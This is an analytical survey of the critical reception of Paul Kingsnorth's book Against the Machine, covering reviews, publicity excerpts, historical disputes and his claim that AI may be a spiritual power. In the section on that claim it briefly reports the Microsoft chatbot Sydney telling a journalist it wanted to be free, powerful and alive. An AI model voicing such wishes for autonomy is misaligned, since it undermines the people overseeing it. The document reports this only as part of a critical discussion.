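# Reception and reviews of Paul Kingsnorth's Against the Machine

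## The book and the range of its reviews

*Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity* is a 2025 book by Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and essayist who lives in rural Ireland. It attacks modern technological society, which Kingsnorth calls "the Machine". He considers artificial intelligence its latest stage. The book became a New York Times bestseller, according to the *Short Biography* on Kingsnorth's website, and reviews came from sources as varied as Catholic and evangelical magazines, free-market think tanks and the environmental press. Reviewers have argued mostly about whether his picture of modern life and of the past is accurate, whether AI could be a spiritual power, as he suspects, and whether his politics give readers anything to do.

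Kingsnorth (born 1972) began as an environmental activist. He chained himself to bridges at Twyford Down in southern England to protest against a new road, and later became deputy editor of *The Ecologist*, according to Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper he once edited. By 2009 he had lost faith in campaigning. That year he co-founded the Dark Mountain Project, which Elizabeth Wainwright, writing in Resurgence, describes as an invitation to writers and artists to imagine stories beyond the myth of progress. In 2014 he moved with his family to a smallholding in Ireland. *Exit Strategy*, Cal Revely-Calder's New Yorker article (2025), describes how he cut the grass there with a scythe and smashed the porcelain toilet to replace it with a composting one. That same summer, *The Wake*, his novel set in eleventh-century Lincolnshire and written in imitation Old English, reached the Booker Prize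 longlist. He explored Zen Buddhism and Wicca, a modern pagan religion, before joining the Romanian Orthodox Church in January 2021.

### Origin and argument

The book began as a series of essays in *The Abbey of Misrule*, a Substack newsletter that Kingsnorth started in 2021 and that now has more than 77,000 subscribers. In *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, a review for the technology and society journal The New Atlantis, Charles Carman treats Covid and Kingsnorth's religious conversion as the backdrop to the essays. Kingsnorth saw the pandemic response as a form of control that had been growing for centuries, and his new faith gave him a religious language for it. He revised the essays into 27 chapters, which Thesis published in the United States and Particular Books in Britain in September 2025.

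At least some of the revision was substantive. In *Imagining Life Outside the Machine*, for the Protestant magazine Mere Orthodoxy, Jeffrey Bilbro recalls a 2023 conference talk in which Kingsnorth listed three foundations of a healthy culture, while the book lists four.

Kingsnorth takes the name "the Machine" from the Welsh poet R. S. Thomas and much of the concept from the American historian Lewis Mumford. It stands for modernity as a single system: "an intersection of money power, state power and increasingly coercive and manipulative technologies". It also stands for the wish for control within people that drives the system. Charles Repp observes in his Philosophy Now review, *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, that the book gives as much space to cars, smartphones and lawnmowers as to AI, although a reader might guess from the title that AI is its subject.

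Kingsnorth argues that human beings once lived within limits set by nature, place, custom and God, and that modern people treat every such limit as a problem to solve. He traces the impulse back to Eden and the Egypt of the pharaohs, but dates the modern system to the last five centuries or so. Aaron Labaree gives the fullest summary of this history in *What Moloch Wants*, in the Cleveland Review of Books. In Kingsnorth's account, Enlightenment thinkers such as Descartes taught Europeans to see nature as mechanism. The enclosures turned English common land into private property and independent peasants into wage labourers. Industry then organised their lives around machines, and Western powers spread the system abroad. Kingsnorth's symbol for that expansion is the "Black Ships", the American squadron that arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open itself to Western trade, and he regards the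 International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as their present-day equivalents.

A religious argument underlies the economic one. Kingsnorth holds that every culture grows around a sacred centre, that the West's was Christianity, and that its loss let money and technology take its place. He calls the result the Great Unsettling, the uprooting of people from land, community, tradition and faith. He thinks a healthy culture rests on the Four Ps (people, place, prayer and the past), but that the Four Ss (science, the self, sex and the screen) have replaced them. In Bilbro's account, each S answers a question that a religion would once have answered: where people come from (science), who they are (the self), what they do (sex) and where they are going (the screen).

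AI comes last in the sequence. Kingsnorth describes the world's computers and cables as a body whose mind is still developing, and he links that mind to the Antichrist, the final deceiver of Christian teaching. He expects no popular revolution, because the Machine is popular. The remaining option he sees is to refuse it by limiting one's own use of technology and keeping the Four Ps alive in small communities at the margins, a position he calls reactionary radicalism.

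### Reception by type of publication

Religious publications gave the book its warmest review and one of its most disappointed. The warmest was *Sage Against the Machine* in First Things, the conservative religious journal that had printed Kingsnorth's conversion essay in 2021. Its reviewer began warily and finished "wishing I had written it", with reservations about how Kingsnorth treats reason. Bilbro is nearly as favourable, and Mere Orthodoxy published two more pieces on the book, *After the Machine* and *The Tragedies of Longing for Home*. Wayfare, a Latter-day Saint magazine, ran two reviews, one of which, *Choosing God or the Machine*, shares Kingsnorth's alarm and his sense that now is the time to change course. In *One Machine to Rule Them All*, for the evangelical magazine Christianity Today, the theologian Justin Ariel Bailey accepts much of the warning but wants a deeper hope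 than Kingsnorth offers.

Reviews in Catholic publications were divided. Catholic World Report calls the book a "penetrating critique" in its headline. In Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025), the reviewer agrees that technocracy dehumanises people but finds the book romantic, too broad in its target and thin on ordinary Christian practice. The Tablet's reviewer opens by drily placing the book within a "current fashion for being against things". Brad East, who teaches theology at Abilene Christian University, wrote in the January 2026 issue of Commonweal that the book was the least compelling work he had read by Kingsnorth, a writer he admires.

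Free-market conservatives had an obvious reason to object to Kingsnorth, who treats capitalism as a disaster, and the review in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, makes that objection. It calls the book "engrossing but often vexing" and its case "fatally incomplete" because Kingsnorth has no interest in data. Christine Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute is gentler. Her Washington Free Beacon review, *Witness to the Great Unsettling*, describes the book as wise and meandering, with vague remedies. The poet J. C. Scharl is the friendliest of the three. Her *Rage Against the Machine. Or Don't*, in the Acton Institute's Religion & Liberty Online, respects the research and treats the history as substantial enough to argue with. Carman, in The New Atlantis, finds the critique frustratingly broad but does not dismiss it.

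Reviewers in left-wing and environmental publications generally praised the book's analysis but doubted its proposed response. John Gray (2025), in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, a review for the New Statesman, welcomed the attack on mainstream environmentalism but called Kingsnorth's answer "unreal, and not entirely coherent". Wainwright, in Resurgence, admired the analysis but thought the part on resistance was the thinnest. The nature writer Mark Cocker made an environmentalist's criticism in a right-wing magazine, The Spectator. In *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?* (2026), he calls the book serious and deeply pessimistic, and is puzzled that a former green campaigner has so little to say about the living world.

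Reviews in the general and literary press ranged from admiring to exasperated. Kirkus Reviews (2025), which serves booksellers and librarians, called the book "spirited—sometimes too spirited" in an early notice. An excerpt from Tyler Austin Harper's review in The Atlantic, posted on Kingsnorth's website, calls it one of the most insightful works on its subjects in some time. Labaree liked the mythmaking but disliked nearly everything else, especially the culture-war complaints. He was also surprised by how kindly the liberal press had treated an author who despises it, with respectful reviews in The New Yorker and the Times Literary Supplement and two features in The New York Times. One of the features was an interview published on 14 November 2025. Its introduction, as reproduced in Kip Currier's post *'This Is the War Against Human Nature'* (2025), describes Kingsnorth as having a "prophetic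 message".

Scharl had predicted that no party, religious group or ideology would embrace the book heartily. She was about right about political groups, since reviewers on both sides accepted only the half of the book that suited them, but she underestimated its appeal to Christians. First Things and Mere Orthodoxy came close to embracing it heartily, though Christian reviewers did not all agree. East and Bilbro, both Christian academics who revere the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry and had followed Kingsnorth for years, reached opposite conclusions about the same chapters.

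### The criticism of its form

East objected to how the book reads, though he was "prepared to adore this book" and had hoped for a new synthesis of technology criticism. He found a "hodgepodge of internet writing" that was neither a coherent book nor a proper collection of essays, and he proposed calling the genre the Substack Book. Newsletters, he argued, reward a certain mood and style. He would have enjoyed any one of the twenty-seven chapters in his inbox, where he had already read some of them. Over nearly three hundred and fifty pages, however, the prophetic tone turned to preaching and the short commands ("Buckle up", "Head for home") stopped working on him. He thought Kingsnorth should have cut the text to a third of its length or started again.

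The Crisis reviewer compared the book to blog posts stitched together, and City Journal's reviewer thought it read like an author thinking aloud. Scharl objected more narrowly to the introduction, whose second-person address and capitalised abstractions she could not bear. She would have given up on a whole book written that way, but found the rest more conventional.

Reviewers disagree about what takes up most of the book. Labaree says half of Kingsnorth's energy goes into culture-war grievances. *Against Doom*, in The Metropolitan Review, says the bulk goes to a "Satanic vision of the internet". Repp found that cars and lawnmowers get as much room as AI. These impressions cannot all be accurate, and their disagreement gives East some support, since readers of a more tightly planned book would probably not differ so much over its main subject.

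Carman also waited for a definition of the Machine and never quite got one. He concluded that the essays are best read as "episodes of an unfolding story" rather than as an argument Kingsnorth means to defend. The story begins when humans first want to control the world and ends when that control destroys them. The book gives this reading some support. After listing the harms of the internet, Kingsnorth declines to prove his case and tells a story instead, in a passage that Bilbro quotes with approval. Labaree, who is far less sympathetic to the book, also thinks the material could have made a good novel.

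Reading the book as a story explains why chapters that work on their own might tire someone who expects each to advance a proof. It is a weaker answer to East's other objection, since repetition and preaching are faults in a story too. But Kingsnorth wants readers to believe and act on his claims about history, economics and machines, and a reader who treats them as episodes in a story has stopped asking whether they are true. Carman does ask, and finds some of the largest claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". He also wishes that Kingsnorth had been more open about his disagreements with the writers he borrows from.

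The First Things reviewer defends the sprawl on different grounds, citing a Cambridge don who divided scholars into dentists, who drill down to the root of one problem, and electricians, who twist wires together. The reviewer considers Kingsnorth an electrician. He leaps from Augustine and Aquinas to Descartes in a single sentence, but the reviewer believes such connections reveal the whole system in a way that a narrower study would miss. This defends the book as an argument better than Carman's defence does. But it holds only where the connections are sound, and the reviewer names several "short-circuits" where they are not.

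### Excerpts and publicity

Readers who know the reviews only through the book's publicity will see few of these reservations. The *What People Say* page on Paul Kingsnorth's website quotes eight publications, all admiringly. The City Journal excerpt calls Kingsnorth "a gifted stylist and a syncretic thinker" and continues, after an ellipsis, "his insights are sharp and layered". The ellipsis replaces the words "At their best", which limited the praise to his better insights. The review ends by crediting Kingsnorth with seeing that technology's place in human life is the argument worth having, but it also accuses him of "an aesthetic pitch for poverty" and says he has not shown that anyone should dismantle the Machine.

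Gray wrote in the New Statesman that no one could read the book and "emerge with their world-view intact". Penguin's Australian page for *Against the Machine* (2026) quotes that sentence accurately, but precedes it with "Invigorating", a word from an earlier paragraph of his review, and omits his conclusion that the answer is unreal. The Spectator excerpt, which likens Kingsnorth to a mix of Frodo Baggins and Ted Kaczynski, does not come from Cocker's review, so readers who take it for the magazine's verdict on the book will miss his criticisms.

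Penguin's Australian page credits The New York Times with calling the book a "trenchant and terrifying account" of how much people have given up for the power and independence that technology seems to offer. Kingsnorth's website correctly credits the sentence to Christianity Today, where it appears word for word in Bailey's review. Penguin's error may be accidental, but it could mislead readers about how far the book's appeal reached, because it presents a theologian's praise in an evangelical magazine as the endorsement of a secular newspaper.

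The endorsements from individual writers also need some care, because several come from people whose work Kingsnorth draws on. Wendell Berry calls *Against the Machine* "well-argued and greatly needed" on Penguin Random House's page for the book. Kingsnorth edited a collection of Berry's essays for British readers and quotes him at the front of *Against the Machine*. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist calls it the most powerful book he has read in years. One of its chapters is about him, and he was the first guest in a podcast series that Kingsnorth made to promote the book.

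## The diagnosis of modern life and the charge of romanticism

Kingsnorth's diagnosis rests on four premises: that the many troubles of modern life have one cause, that this cause is a drive to abolish limits, that older ways of life were more human, and that the gains of modernity do not outweigh its losses. A reader can accept some of these without the others. Ryan Fazio, reviewing the book for the Chicago magazine Bridge in *Paul Kingsnorth, “Against the Machine”* (2026), considers this a fault. He writes that he could agree about capitalism and uprootedness and still easily set aside the more provocative claims, and that a more sharply argued book would have made him deal with the whole.

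Few reviewers denied that Kingsnorth had identified a real problem. The First Things reviewer thought his vision true "both in its broad strokes and in the particulars". Gray agreed that people's lives consist more and more of dealings with machines, and that algorithms regulate what they watch, hear and buy. Felicia Wu Song, a sociologist who has worried about digital technology since the late 1990s, credited Kingsnorth in Mere Orthodoxy with a "devastating analysis", although she rejected much of his politics. Even the City Journal reviewer found him persuasive on the need for roots. Reviewers dispute his explanation of the problem and the past he compares it with, and they call him romantic on these points.

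### One cause for many ills

Carman looks for the cause in Kingsnorth's account and finds many candidates. Kingsnorth describes the Machine as a tendency within people, as a new god and as a ruler disguised as the economy. He finds it in Eden and ancient Egypt, thinks Augustine and Aquinas contributed to it, and believes that any society that becomes mainly urban is already on a destructive course. Carman calls the result "a great everything pointing in many directions" and asks who is free of the Machine if its sign is a drive for ambition and control. The Crisis reviewer lists both nationalism and open borders, and both leftism and conservatism, among the things the term covers, and concludes that it means little more than "modernity". East, in Commonweal, considers it a catchall for everything Kingsnorth hates about the age.

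The objection is serious because a wish for control as old as Eden cannot by itself explain why factories appeared in eighteenth-century England, or why smartphones appeared when they did. Kingsnorth can answer that the Enlightenment, capitalism and the decline of Christianity released an impulse that older societies had restrained. But then those later developments explain the modern system, and his references to Eden and Egypt add little to the explanation.

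Reviewers also disagree about which of those events he thinks matters most. Song finds that he treats only ideas and beliefs as causes of historical change. She contrasts him with early sociologists such as Max Weber and Georg Simmel, who had similar fears about modern life but traced them to markets and states taking over the role of family and village. Rosen, in the Washington Free Beacon, accuses him of techno-determinism and quotes his remark that technology is "the driver of all change". The Crisis reviewer finds an echo of Marx in his claim that the present results from a long conflict between "the merchant class and everyone else". Each reviewer can cite the text in support, and Fazio describes a mind map that illustrates the problem. It has THE MACHINE at the centre and arrows pointing inward from capitalism, liberalism, colonialism and the rest, with little to show how the items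 at the edge affect one another.

The First Things reviewer, who likened Kingsnorth to an electrician rather than a dentist, admits that he sometimes wanted him to slow down and drill, but still thinks the book's depth comes from its breadth. One connection he admires is Kingsnorth's argument that technology-minded environmentalists, whom he calls "Machine Greens", focus on climate change rather than soil erosion, mass extinction and the collapse of human cultures because it suits numbers and technical answers. A specialist in carbon emissions might never notice this, and readers can check it. Other connections are weaker. Cocker points to a chapter on home heating that associates wood fires with people, place, prayer and the past, and air-source heat pumps with the Machine. He doubts that the details of modern life will fit any moral scheme with only two sides.

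Carman's own reply to the objection comes from an Agatha Christie story, "The Cornish Mystery". Mrs Pengelley tells Hercule Poirot she fears someone is slowly poisoning her, though her doctor has diagnosed gastritis. Poirot is interested but waits until the next day to visit, and by then she is dead. Carman observes that slow poisoning works because each symptom has an innocent explanation, and anyone who waits for certainty will wait too long. He thinks Kingsnorth's warning may be like Mrs Pengelley's, and that people may have to act on it before they are sure of the details.

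This is a fair argument for taking the warning seriously, but it does little to support the claim that there is one cause. Mrs Pengelley was right that she was being poisoned, but she wrongly suspected her husband, even though she had noticed that she felt better when a certain person was away. Kingsnorth doesn't have even that kind of evidence, since the Machine as he describes it is never away. The more sympathetic critics think roughly that he is right about the harm but wrong about its cause.

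### The drive to abolish limits

Kingsnorth writes that the Machine's goal is "the replacement of nature with technology", so that human beings control everything around them. Tyler Austin Harper, reviewing the book for The Atlantic, thinks its real insight is its account of this hostility to limits. Rosen finds the passages on roots, the body and human limits the most powerful in the book. Fazio and the philosopher Andrew Edgar apply the idea of hostility to limits to Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. In *Book Review* (2026), written for a journal of the Sea of Faith Network, Edgar calls it absurd to answer an ecological crisis by looking for another planet to colonise, and says that such plans distract people from changing how they live on this one.

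Harper's objection is that pacemakers, prosthetic limbs and condoms breach natural limits too. If overcoming a natural limit is wrong, all three are wrong, which very few readers will accept. Kingsnorth therefore needs a way to tell which limits people should respect. He could say that a pacemaker restores what a healthy heart does and a prosthetic limb replaces a lost one, so both respect the body's natural form. Condoms are harder to justify this way, because they stop a healthy body from doing what it otherwise would. He might reject condoms, as some Christians do, but he would then be relying on a religious teaching about sex rather than a general rule about limits.

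The missing rule matters most where Kingsnorth uses the idea to condemn people's choices. According to Edgar, Kingsnorth holds that transgender surgery is wrong because it violates a limit inherent in human beings. Edgar objects that this is insensitive to people who suffer. The argument is also incomplete, because surgeons interfere with the body's natural course every day and Kingsnorth has to show why this case is different.

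The Crisis reviewer proposes a different test, taken from Aristotle, of whether people use technology in the right way, for the right reason and toward the right end. That test would allow the pacemaker but could still rule out much screen time. Kingsnorth could probably accept many of its results, but he would find it harder to accept the implication that the fault lies in particular uses and not in the whole system.

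A similar problem affects his writing about reason, which he often treats as an instrument of control. The First Things reviewer quotes his claim that "Reason, in and of itself, has always been little more than a fiction" and replies that he has mistaken one kind of reason for all of it. Descartes' rationalism was new in its time, and it made reason more powerful by narrowing its scope. For Aquinas, the intellect reached the inner nature of a thing, and reason at its highest was inseparable from love. Kingsnorth ignores this older idea, but he needs it. People who want to resist the Machine have to be able to say that its account of the world is false, which requires reasons as well as stories.

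Carman makes the same complaint about Kingsnorth's vocabulary, saying that he urges people to be "reasonable rather than rational" without satisfactorily explaining why one is good and the other is not. Carman is particularly struck by Kingsnorth's use of McGilchrist. McGilchrist's *The Master and His Emissary* argues that the brain's left hemisphere analyses and manipulates while the right sees things whole, and that the West has let the left take charge. Kingsnorth presents this as support for his attack on the "gaze of the Machine", which he identifies with reason and money, among other things. But McGilchrist had anticipated this reading and objected to it. He credits the left hemisphere with helping to achieve "nothing less than civilisation itself", and says he is passionately opposed to anyone who would abandon clarity and precision.

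McGilchrist endorsed the book, which suggests he does not think the difference ruins it. Kingsnorth could also repair many of the passages by replacing "reason" with "rationalism". The First Things reviewer raises a problem that this change would not fix. A hasty appeal to brain science suggests that neuroscience can settle questions of history and philosophy, which would make science the final authority in a book that denies it that role.

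### Whether older ways of life were more human

The charge of romanticism is strongest against Kingsnorth's picture of the past. The City Journal reviewer calls it *nostalgie de la boue*, "nostalgia for the mud", and cites the writer Geoff Dyer on centuries of rural life in which hardship greatly outweighed any chance of treats or abundance. Borrowing an eighteenth-century observer's words, Kingsnorth writes of the enclosures that capitalism took away people's "comfortable" and partial independence and gave them "the precarious condition of mere hirelings". Labaree replies that this comfortable independence included "quite a lot of malnutrition, death in childbirth, and illiteracy".

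Economic historians have measured some of the effects of enclosure. From about 1750, Parliament let the owners of roughly three-quarters of a parish's land, by value, turn its open fields and commons into private farms even if their neighbours objected. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, estimate that this raised wheat yields by 45 per cent in parishes where enclosure depended on getting a bill through Parliament. They estimate an average effect of only about 10 per cent, and the historian Robert Allen had earlier found a difference of 1.9 per cent. Enclosure therefore probably produced more food, though estimates of how much vary widely. It also made landholding far more unequal. A farmer with 20 acres could face costs of £240, almost five times what the farm earned in a year, and Robinson explains in an essay for the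 Hoover Institution that smallholders without savings had to sell. Jane Humphries, in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, argues that common rights were valuable to working people, especially women and children, and that families who lost them came to depend more on wages. According to *‘The Bull is Half the Herd’*, a paper on enclosure from 1750 to 1850, villagers who had kept cows on the common ended up worse off even when they received some land in exchange. These findings support what Kingsnorth says about independence and hirelings, but not the word "comfortable". Labaree's objection stands because none of these studies measures hunger, childbirth or literacy.

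Kingsnorth writes that planners in London and the Dutch engineer Cornelius Vermuyden drained the fens, the wetlands of eastern England, in the 1630s and destroyed a way of life built on fishing, fowling and reed-cutting. *The Romance of the Machine*, a Substack essay by Humane Pursuits, compares this account with the work of the economist Margaret Albright Knittl and calls it a "just-so story". Local landowners had wanted drainage since at least the 1590s, and a body of local gentry made the main agreement with the Earl of Bedford in 1631, before Vermuyden had a leading part. The riots against drainage were mostly in the drier east, where residents lost up to two-thirds of their grazing, and there were none in the wetter district around Wisbech, which benefited more.

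These details undermine the contrast between scheming outsiders and a united local people. The losses were real, since the people who rioted were the ones who had lost the most pasture. But the details suggest that some fen-dwellers gained from the change, and Kingsnorth leaves those people out. Humane Pursuits finds a similar omission in his chapter on Japan, where he presents the American ships as menacing but does not mention the cruelty of the samurai.

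Friendly reviewers deny that Kingsnorth wants to return to the past. Scharl says he is not calling for a return to feudalism "or to anything else", and Bilbro calls him "neither nostalgic nor utopian". Bilbro accepts that the history is sometimes imprecise or too simple, but excuses this because Kingsnorth is seeking something deeper, the slow work of finding stories a culture can live by. The Humane Pursuits essayist, who is also a Christian, rejects this excuse. His faith depends on certain events having happened, and he holds stories about the fens to the same standard.

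The First Things reviewer is bolder, arguing that Kingsnorth could do with a little more nostalgia. By this he means a longing for the "glimpse of eternity" that earlier ages shared, not for an impossible return to the past. On this view, medieval villagers may have been hungry and illiterate and still have known something about God that their descendants have forgotten. This is the best answer to Labaree in any of the reviews, because no figure for wheat yields or infant deaths can refute it, but it defends a different claim from Kingsnorth's. He says that older communities lived better in this world, with more independence and closer ties to each other and the land, and an appeal to eternity doesn't support that claim when a historian questions one of his examples.

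Song distrusts Kingsnorth's longing for the past for a different reason. She is a child of migration across the Pacific, and when she was growing up in the United States, people continually asked her where she was from. Kingsnorth values that question, but she took it to mean that she did not belong. She doubts that people like her have a place in the past he wants to recover. Her objection would apply even if his history were correct in every detail, because a close-knit village can still exclude people.

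### Weighing gains against losses

The City Journal reviewer lists things modernity has provided, including clean water, cancer treatments, dentistry, refrigeration and more time with one's family. He says the fact that Kingsnorth is personally unmoved by these "is no argument". He adds that Kingsnorth predicts the end of prosperity without making an empirical case for that either.

Kingsnorth would say that the list misses the point. In a passage that Rosen quotes, he grants that people have every gadget, recipe and exotic holiday available to them, but says they lack meaning and roots, which better dentistry does not supply. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that living standards settle the matter, but claiming that the losses outweigh the gains requires comparing them, and Kingsnorth spends very little time on the gains. Some of the losses can also be measured. The City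 Journal reviewer himself mentions falling birth rates and worsening mental health, which Kingsnorth could have used as evidence. Instead, Kingsnorth writes of the harm done by the internet that "by now you either agree or you don't", which gives undecided readers no reason to agree.

Gray's objection is harder to answer because it concerns survival. About eight billion people were alive in 2025, and he expects nearly ten billion by 2050. Fossil fuels made this growth possible. Gray argues that most of these people would never have been born without shipping, railways, refrigerators and mechanised farming, and that most would probably die if these were lost. He thinks Kingsnorth looks forward to a breakdown of the system, "seemingly with hope", and he offers Russia after the Bolshevik coup as an example of such a breakdown. The empire split into nearly thirty states. Transport failed, and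 local economies replaced the emerging industrial one, as Kingsnorth might wish, but Red and White armies preyed on them. Around ten million people died, eight million of them from famine and disease. The Bolsheviks won because they were better organised and more methodically cruel, and because they promised to end the anarchy. They then forced the peasants into collective farms, and millions more died.

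The example is imperfect evidence, because Russia was fighting a civil war and nobody can say how many people would have died from the loss of railways and industry alone. It is still a good reason not to hope for collapse, but it is a weaker objection to gradually loosening the Machine's hold, which is closer to what Kingsnorth advises. He also knows that people depend on the Machine. In a passage that Carman quotes, he imagines it as a web that "surrounds us and pins us and provides for us", so he sees dependence as part of the harm. But people who depend on a harmful system can still die if it suddenly stops, and Kingsnorth does not explain how billions of people could safely depend on it less. Gray prefers a proposal by the scientist James Lovelock, who wanted to use nuclear power, genetically modified crops and vertical farms to feed people on less land and return the rest to nature.

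Kingsnorth weighs gains and losses in one passage about a holiday in a small tourist town. He suddenly sees that everything around him serves "the immediate gratification of the senses", including the burgers, cappuccinos, golf courses, tea rooms and old castles. He decides that this is what his society is all about. He adds that such towns stay pleasant because their waste ends up elsewhere, including fifty million tonnes of discarded electronics a year, much of it shipped to the poorest countries.

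The first part amused Labaree. He thinks Kingsnorth, like many sensitive people on holiday, disliked having to put up with popular amusements, and then mistook his distaste for a discovery about civilisation. The Crisis reviewer concentrates on the waste, and objects that Kingsnorth holds the families who run chocolate shops and cafés morally responsible for ruining the planet.

Labaree is right about Kingsnorth's epiphany. People go to holiday towns to enjoy themselves, so a street full of treats is poor evidence of what they care about for the rest of the year. Edgar notices the same habit in Kingsnorth's remarks on cities, which imply that everyone there is miserable, although many people like living in them. But Labaree does not mention the waste, which is a matter of fact and would be just as bad whatever Kingsnorth's tastes were. The Crisis reviewer quotes the passage on waste but reads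 it unfairly, since Kingsnorth writes of "our excited purchases" and so blames customers, himself included, more than shopkeepers. The main weakness in Kingsnorth's argument is that discarded electronics, such as televisions and phones, have very little to do with tea rooms and old castles, so his evidence supports a narrower complaint than the one he makes.

After this passage, the Crisis reviewer calls Kingsnorth romantic. By this he means a tone of resignation, in which life is never as it should be and nobody can do much about it, which is different from City Journal's charge of nostalgia for the mud. Kingsnorth hates computers but must use one, and he says he hates cars although his VW camper van was "the best thing I ever bought". The reviewer suggests that if Kingsnorth values the writing he does on his computer, the computer may be a qualified good rather than a necessary evil. In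 a passage that the First Things reviewer quotes, Kingsnorth answers that he cannot feed his family without writing or reach readers without a digital platform. That explains why he uses a computer, but not why he bought the van, which he seems simply to have enjoyed.

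## The claim that AI is a spiritual power

Kingsnorth does suggest a single cause of the kind reviewers looked for in his history, but it is supernatural. He suspects that an evil power is at work in modern technology and that people are building it a body. In the chapter "The Universal," he collects what AI's creators have said about their work and connects AI with the Antichrist. The Crisis reviewer, who disliked much of the rest, thought this chapter showed Kingsnorth's real strength.

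### The argument and its premises

Kingsnorth made an early version of the argument in a 2023 essay for The Free Press. The essay draws on a two-hour conversation in which a Microsoft chatbot known as Sydney told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. The transcript gave Kingsnorth the impression of "some being struggling to be born". He also cites the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who wrote in 1964 that electric technology had extended the human nervous system around the globe and would eventually simulate consciousness. Rudolf Steiner, the occultist who founded anthroposophy, expected a cold, calculating spirit named Ahriman to take physical form at about the present time, and in 1986 the computer scientist David Black proposed that computers would provide that form. Kingsnorth does not accept Steiner's theology, but he thinks these writers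 all saw the same thing coming. He concludes that the world's computers are "a body whose mind is in the process of developing". He describes the internet as its nervous system and says its mind grows from everything that people put online.

He was less definite when he promoted the book. When Freddie Sayers (2025) read that line back to him in the UnHerd interview *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, Kingsnorth stood by it but said he did not know whether the mind was the Antichrist, a man, something demonic or something humans could create. He called his view "an intuition" that he was not trying to prove. He put it to Ross Douthat of The New York Times as a question: "Are we creating these things or are we summoning them?" The description of Christianity Today's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025), his podcast interview with the evangelical writer Russell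 Moore, is bolder. It compares the internet to a giant Ouija board and calls AI an "invocation", though these may be the programme's words rather than his.

Reviewers have both overstated and understated Kingsnorth's position. Ryan Fairchild, in Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*, says that Kingsnorth names the Machine as the Antichrist. Will Hoyt, in *Is AI the Anti-Christ?* (2026), a review for the Catholic magazine New Oxford Review, says that Kingsnorth avoids the term. The sentence that Labaree quotes from the book is somewhere between the two, saying that AI, "on the right lips", can sound like another way of saying "Antichrist".

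Kingsnorth's argument needs three premises: AI's builders describe their work as bringing a god, or a new kind of being, into the world; Christianity has lost its hold on the West and left a place that something else will fill; and spirits exist, some of them evil. He thinks that anyone who accepts all three should at least ask whether AI is a spirit.

Kingsnorth has the most evidence for the premise about the builders, but he quotes some of it loosely. The journalist Ezra Klein had asked AI developers why they kept working if they thought a calamity was possible. He reported that many of them, though not all, felt a responsibility to "usher this new form of intelligence into the world". In the Free Press essay, Kingsnorth calls "usher" an interesting choice of verb and asks who is arriving. But Klein chose the verb when summarizing several conversations. Later in the essay, Kingsnorth quotes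 the developers as feeling that they are "ushering a new consciousness into the world", and in the later UnHerd interview the wording is "new being". These changes matter because "intelligence" may refer only to something a program can do, while "being" implies someone who could arrive.

Kingsnorth's quotations about God come mostly from transhumanists and futurists rather than from engineers at AI companies. Martine Rothblatt says "we are making God", and Ray Kurzweil of Google, when asked whether God exists, answered "Not yet". Paul Tyson, who reviewed the book for the Australian Christian journal Zadok Perspectives and accepts its demonic reading of AI, replies that these people are not fringe figures. Even if they are not, Kingsnorth believes only half of what they say. He uses the Orthodox word *prelest* (spiritual delusion) for people who imagine that they are ushering in something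 divine when they are really ushering in "the precise opposite". He accepts their claim that something is coming but thinks they are deluded about what it is, and he does not explain why he trusts them on the first point.

The premise about Christianity's decline is open to a historical objection. Duncan Reyburn, in the more admiring of the two Wayfare reviews, accepts the premise and calls Progress "the demonic force that stepped in when God was denied a say". But Fairchild cites David Noble, who argues in *The Religion of Technology* that Christians gave technology a religious purpose about a thousand years ago. The philosopher Johannes Scotus Erigena called the mechanical arts "man's links with the Divine". If Noble is right, faith in technology developed within Christianity, before Christianity declined. Even if the decline left an empty place, money or the nation could fill it without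 any spirit being involved.

Many secular readers will deny that spirits exist, but Christians cannot easily do so. Stephen McAlpine, a Reformed reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, explains why an Orthodox convert would readily see AI as a spiritual power. Orthodox Christians treat icons as openings through which people reach the divine, and presumably evil has such openings too. McAlpine wonders whether AI is "merely the bait" for something darker. However, a Christian who believes in demons still needs a further reason to think that they use computers.

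### Three claims and the evidence for them

Kingsnorth's argument makes three claims that need different evidence: that AI's builders hold something like a religion, that AI harms its users' spiritual lives, and that a non-human will acts through it. Reviewers often move from one claim to another without noticing. The Crisis reviewer writes that the words of AI's creators will open readers' eyes and that Kingsnorth's account "only confirms my suspicions that AI is demonic". But the creators' words are evidence of what some people believe, not of a spirit acting through AI. People can worship a thing that has no spirit in it, as the Hebrew prophets said of those who bowed down to blocks of wood.

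The claim about the builders' religion is the best supported. Rothblatt has founded a religion, Terasem, and Klein's "many—not all" suggests that a milder sense of mission is common among developers. Interviews with a representative sample could show how common it is.

Cocker, in The Spectator, reports that half of those working in Silicon Valley "apparently" think the latest developments pose a significant risk to humankind. This is probably a loose version of a figure in the Free Press essay, where Kingsnorth writes that over half of the AI developers polled saw at least a ten per cent chance of human extinction. He took the figure from a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, and does not name the poll. Cocker's version widens AI developers to everyone in Silicon Valley and turns a stated chance of extinction into an unspecified risk. The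 original figure dates from 2023 at the latest, so it is poor evidence of what developers think now, and it is not evidence about demons, since an atheist can also expect a badly designed machine to kill people.

Researchers could test whether AI harms its users' spiritual lives by following users over several years to see whether they pray less, worship less or find it harder to be still than similar people who avoid it. Believers and atheists could agree on the result. Kingsnorth has only anecdotes, and some are not about AI. For instance, he was dismayed to find monks with smartphones on Mount Athos, the centre of Orthodox monastic life in Greece. A New York Times essay of January 2026, which Currier quotes on his blog, is more relevant. It argues that people now use language and habits of mind for AI that they normally keep for gods. A Christian would call that idolatry and therefore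 harmful in itself, but it could happen even if the machine had no will of its own.

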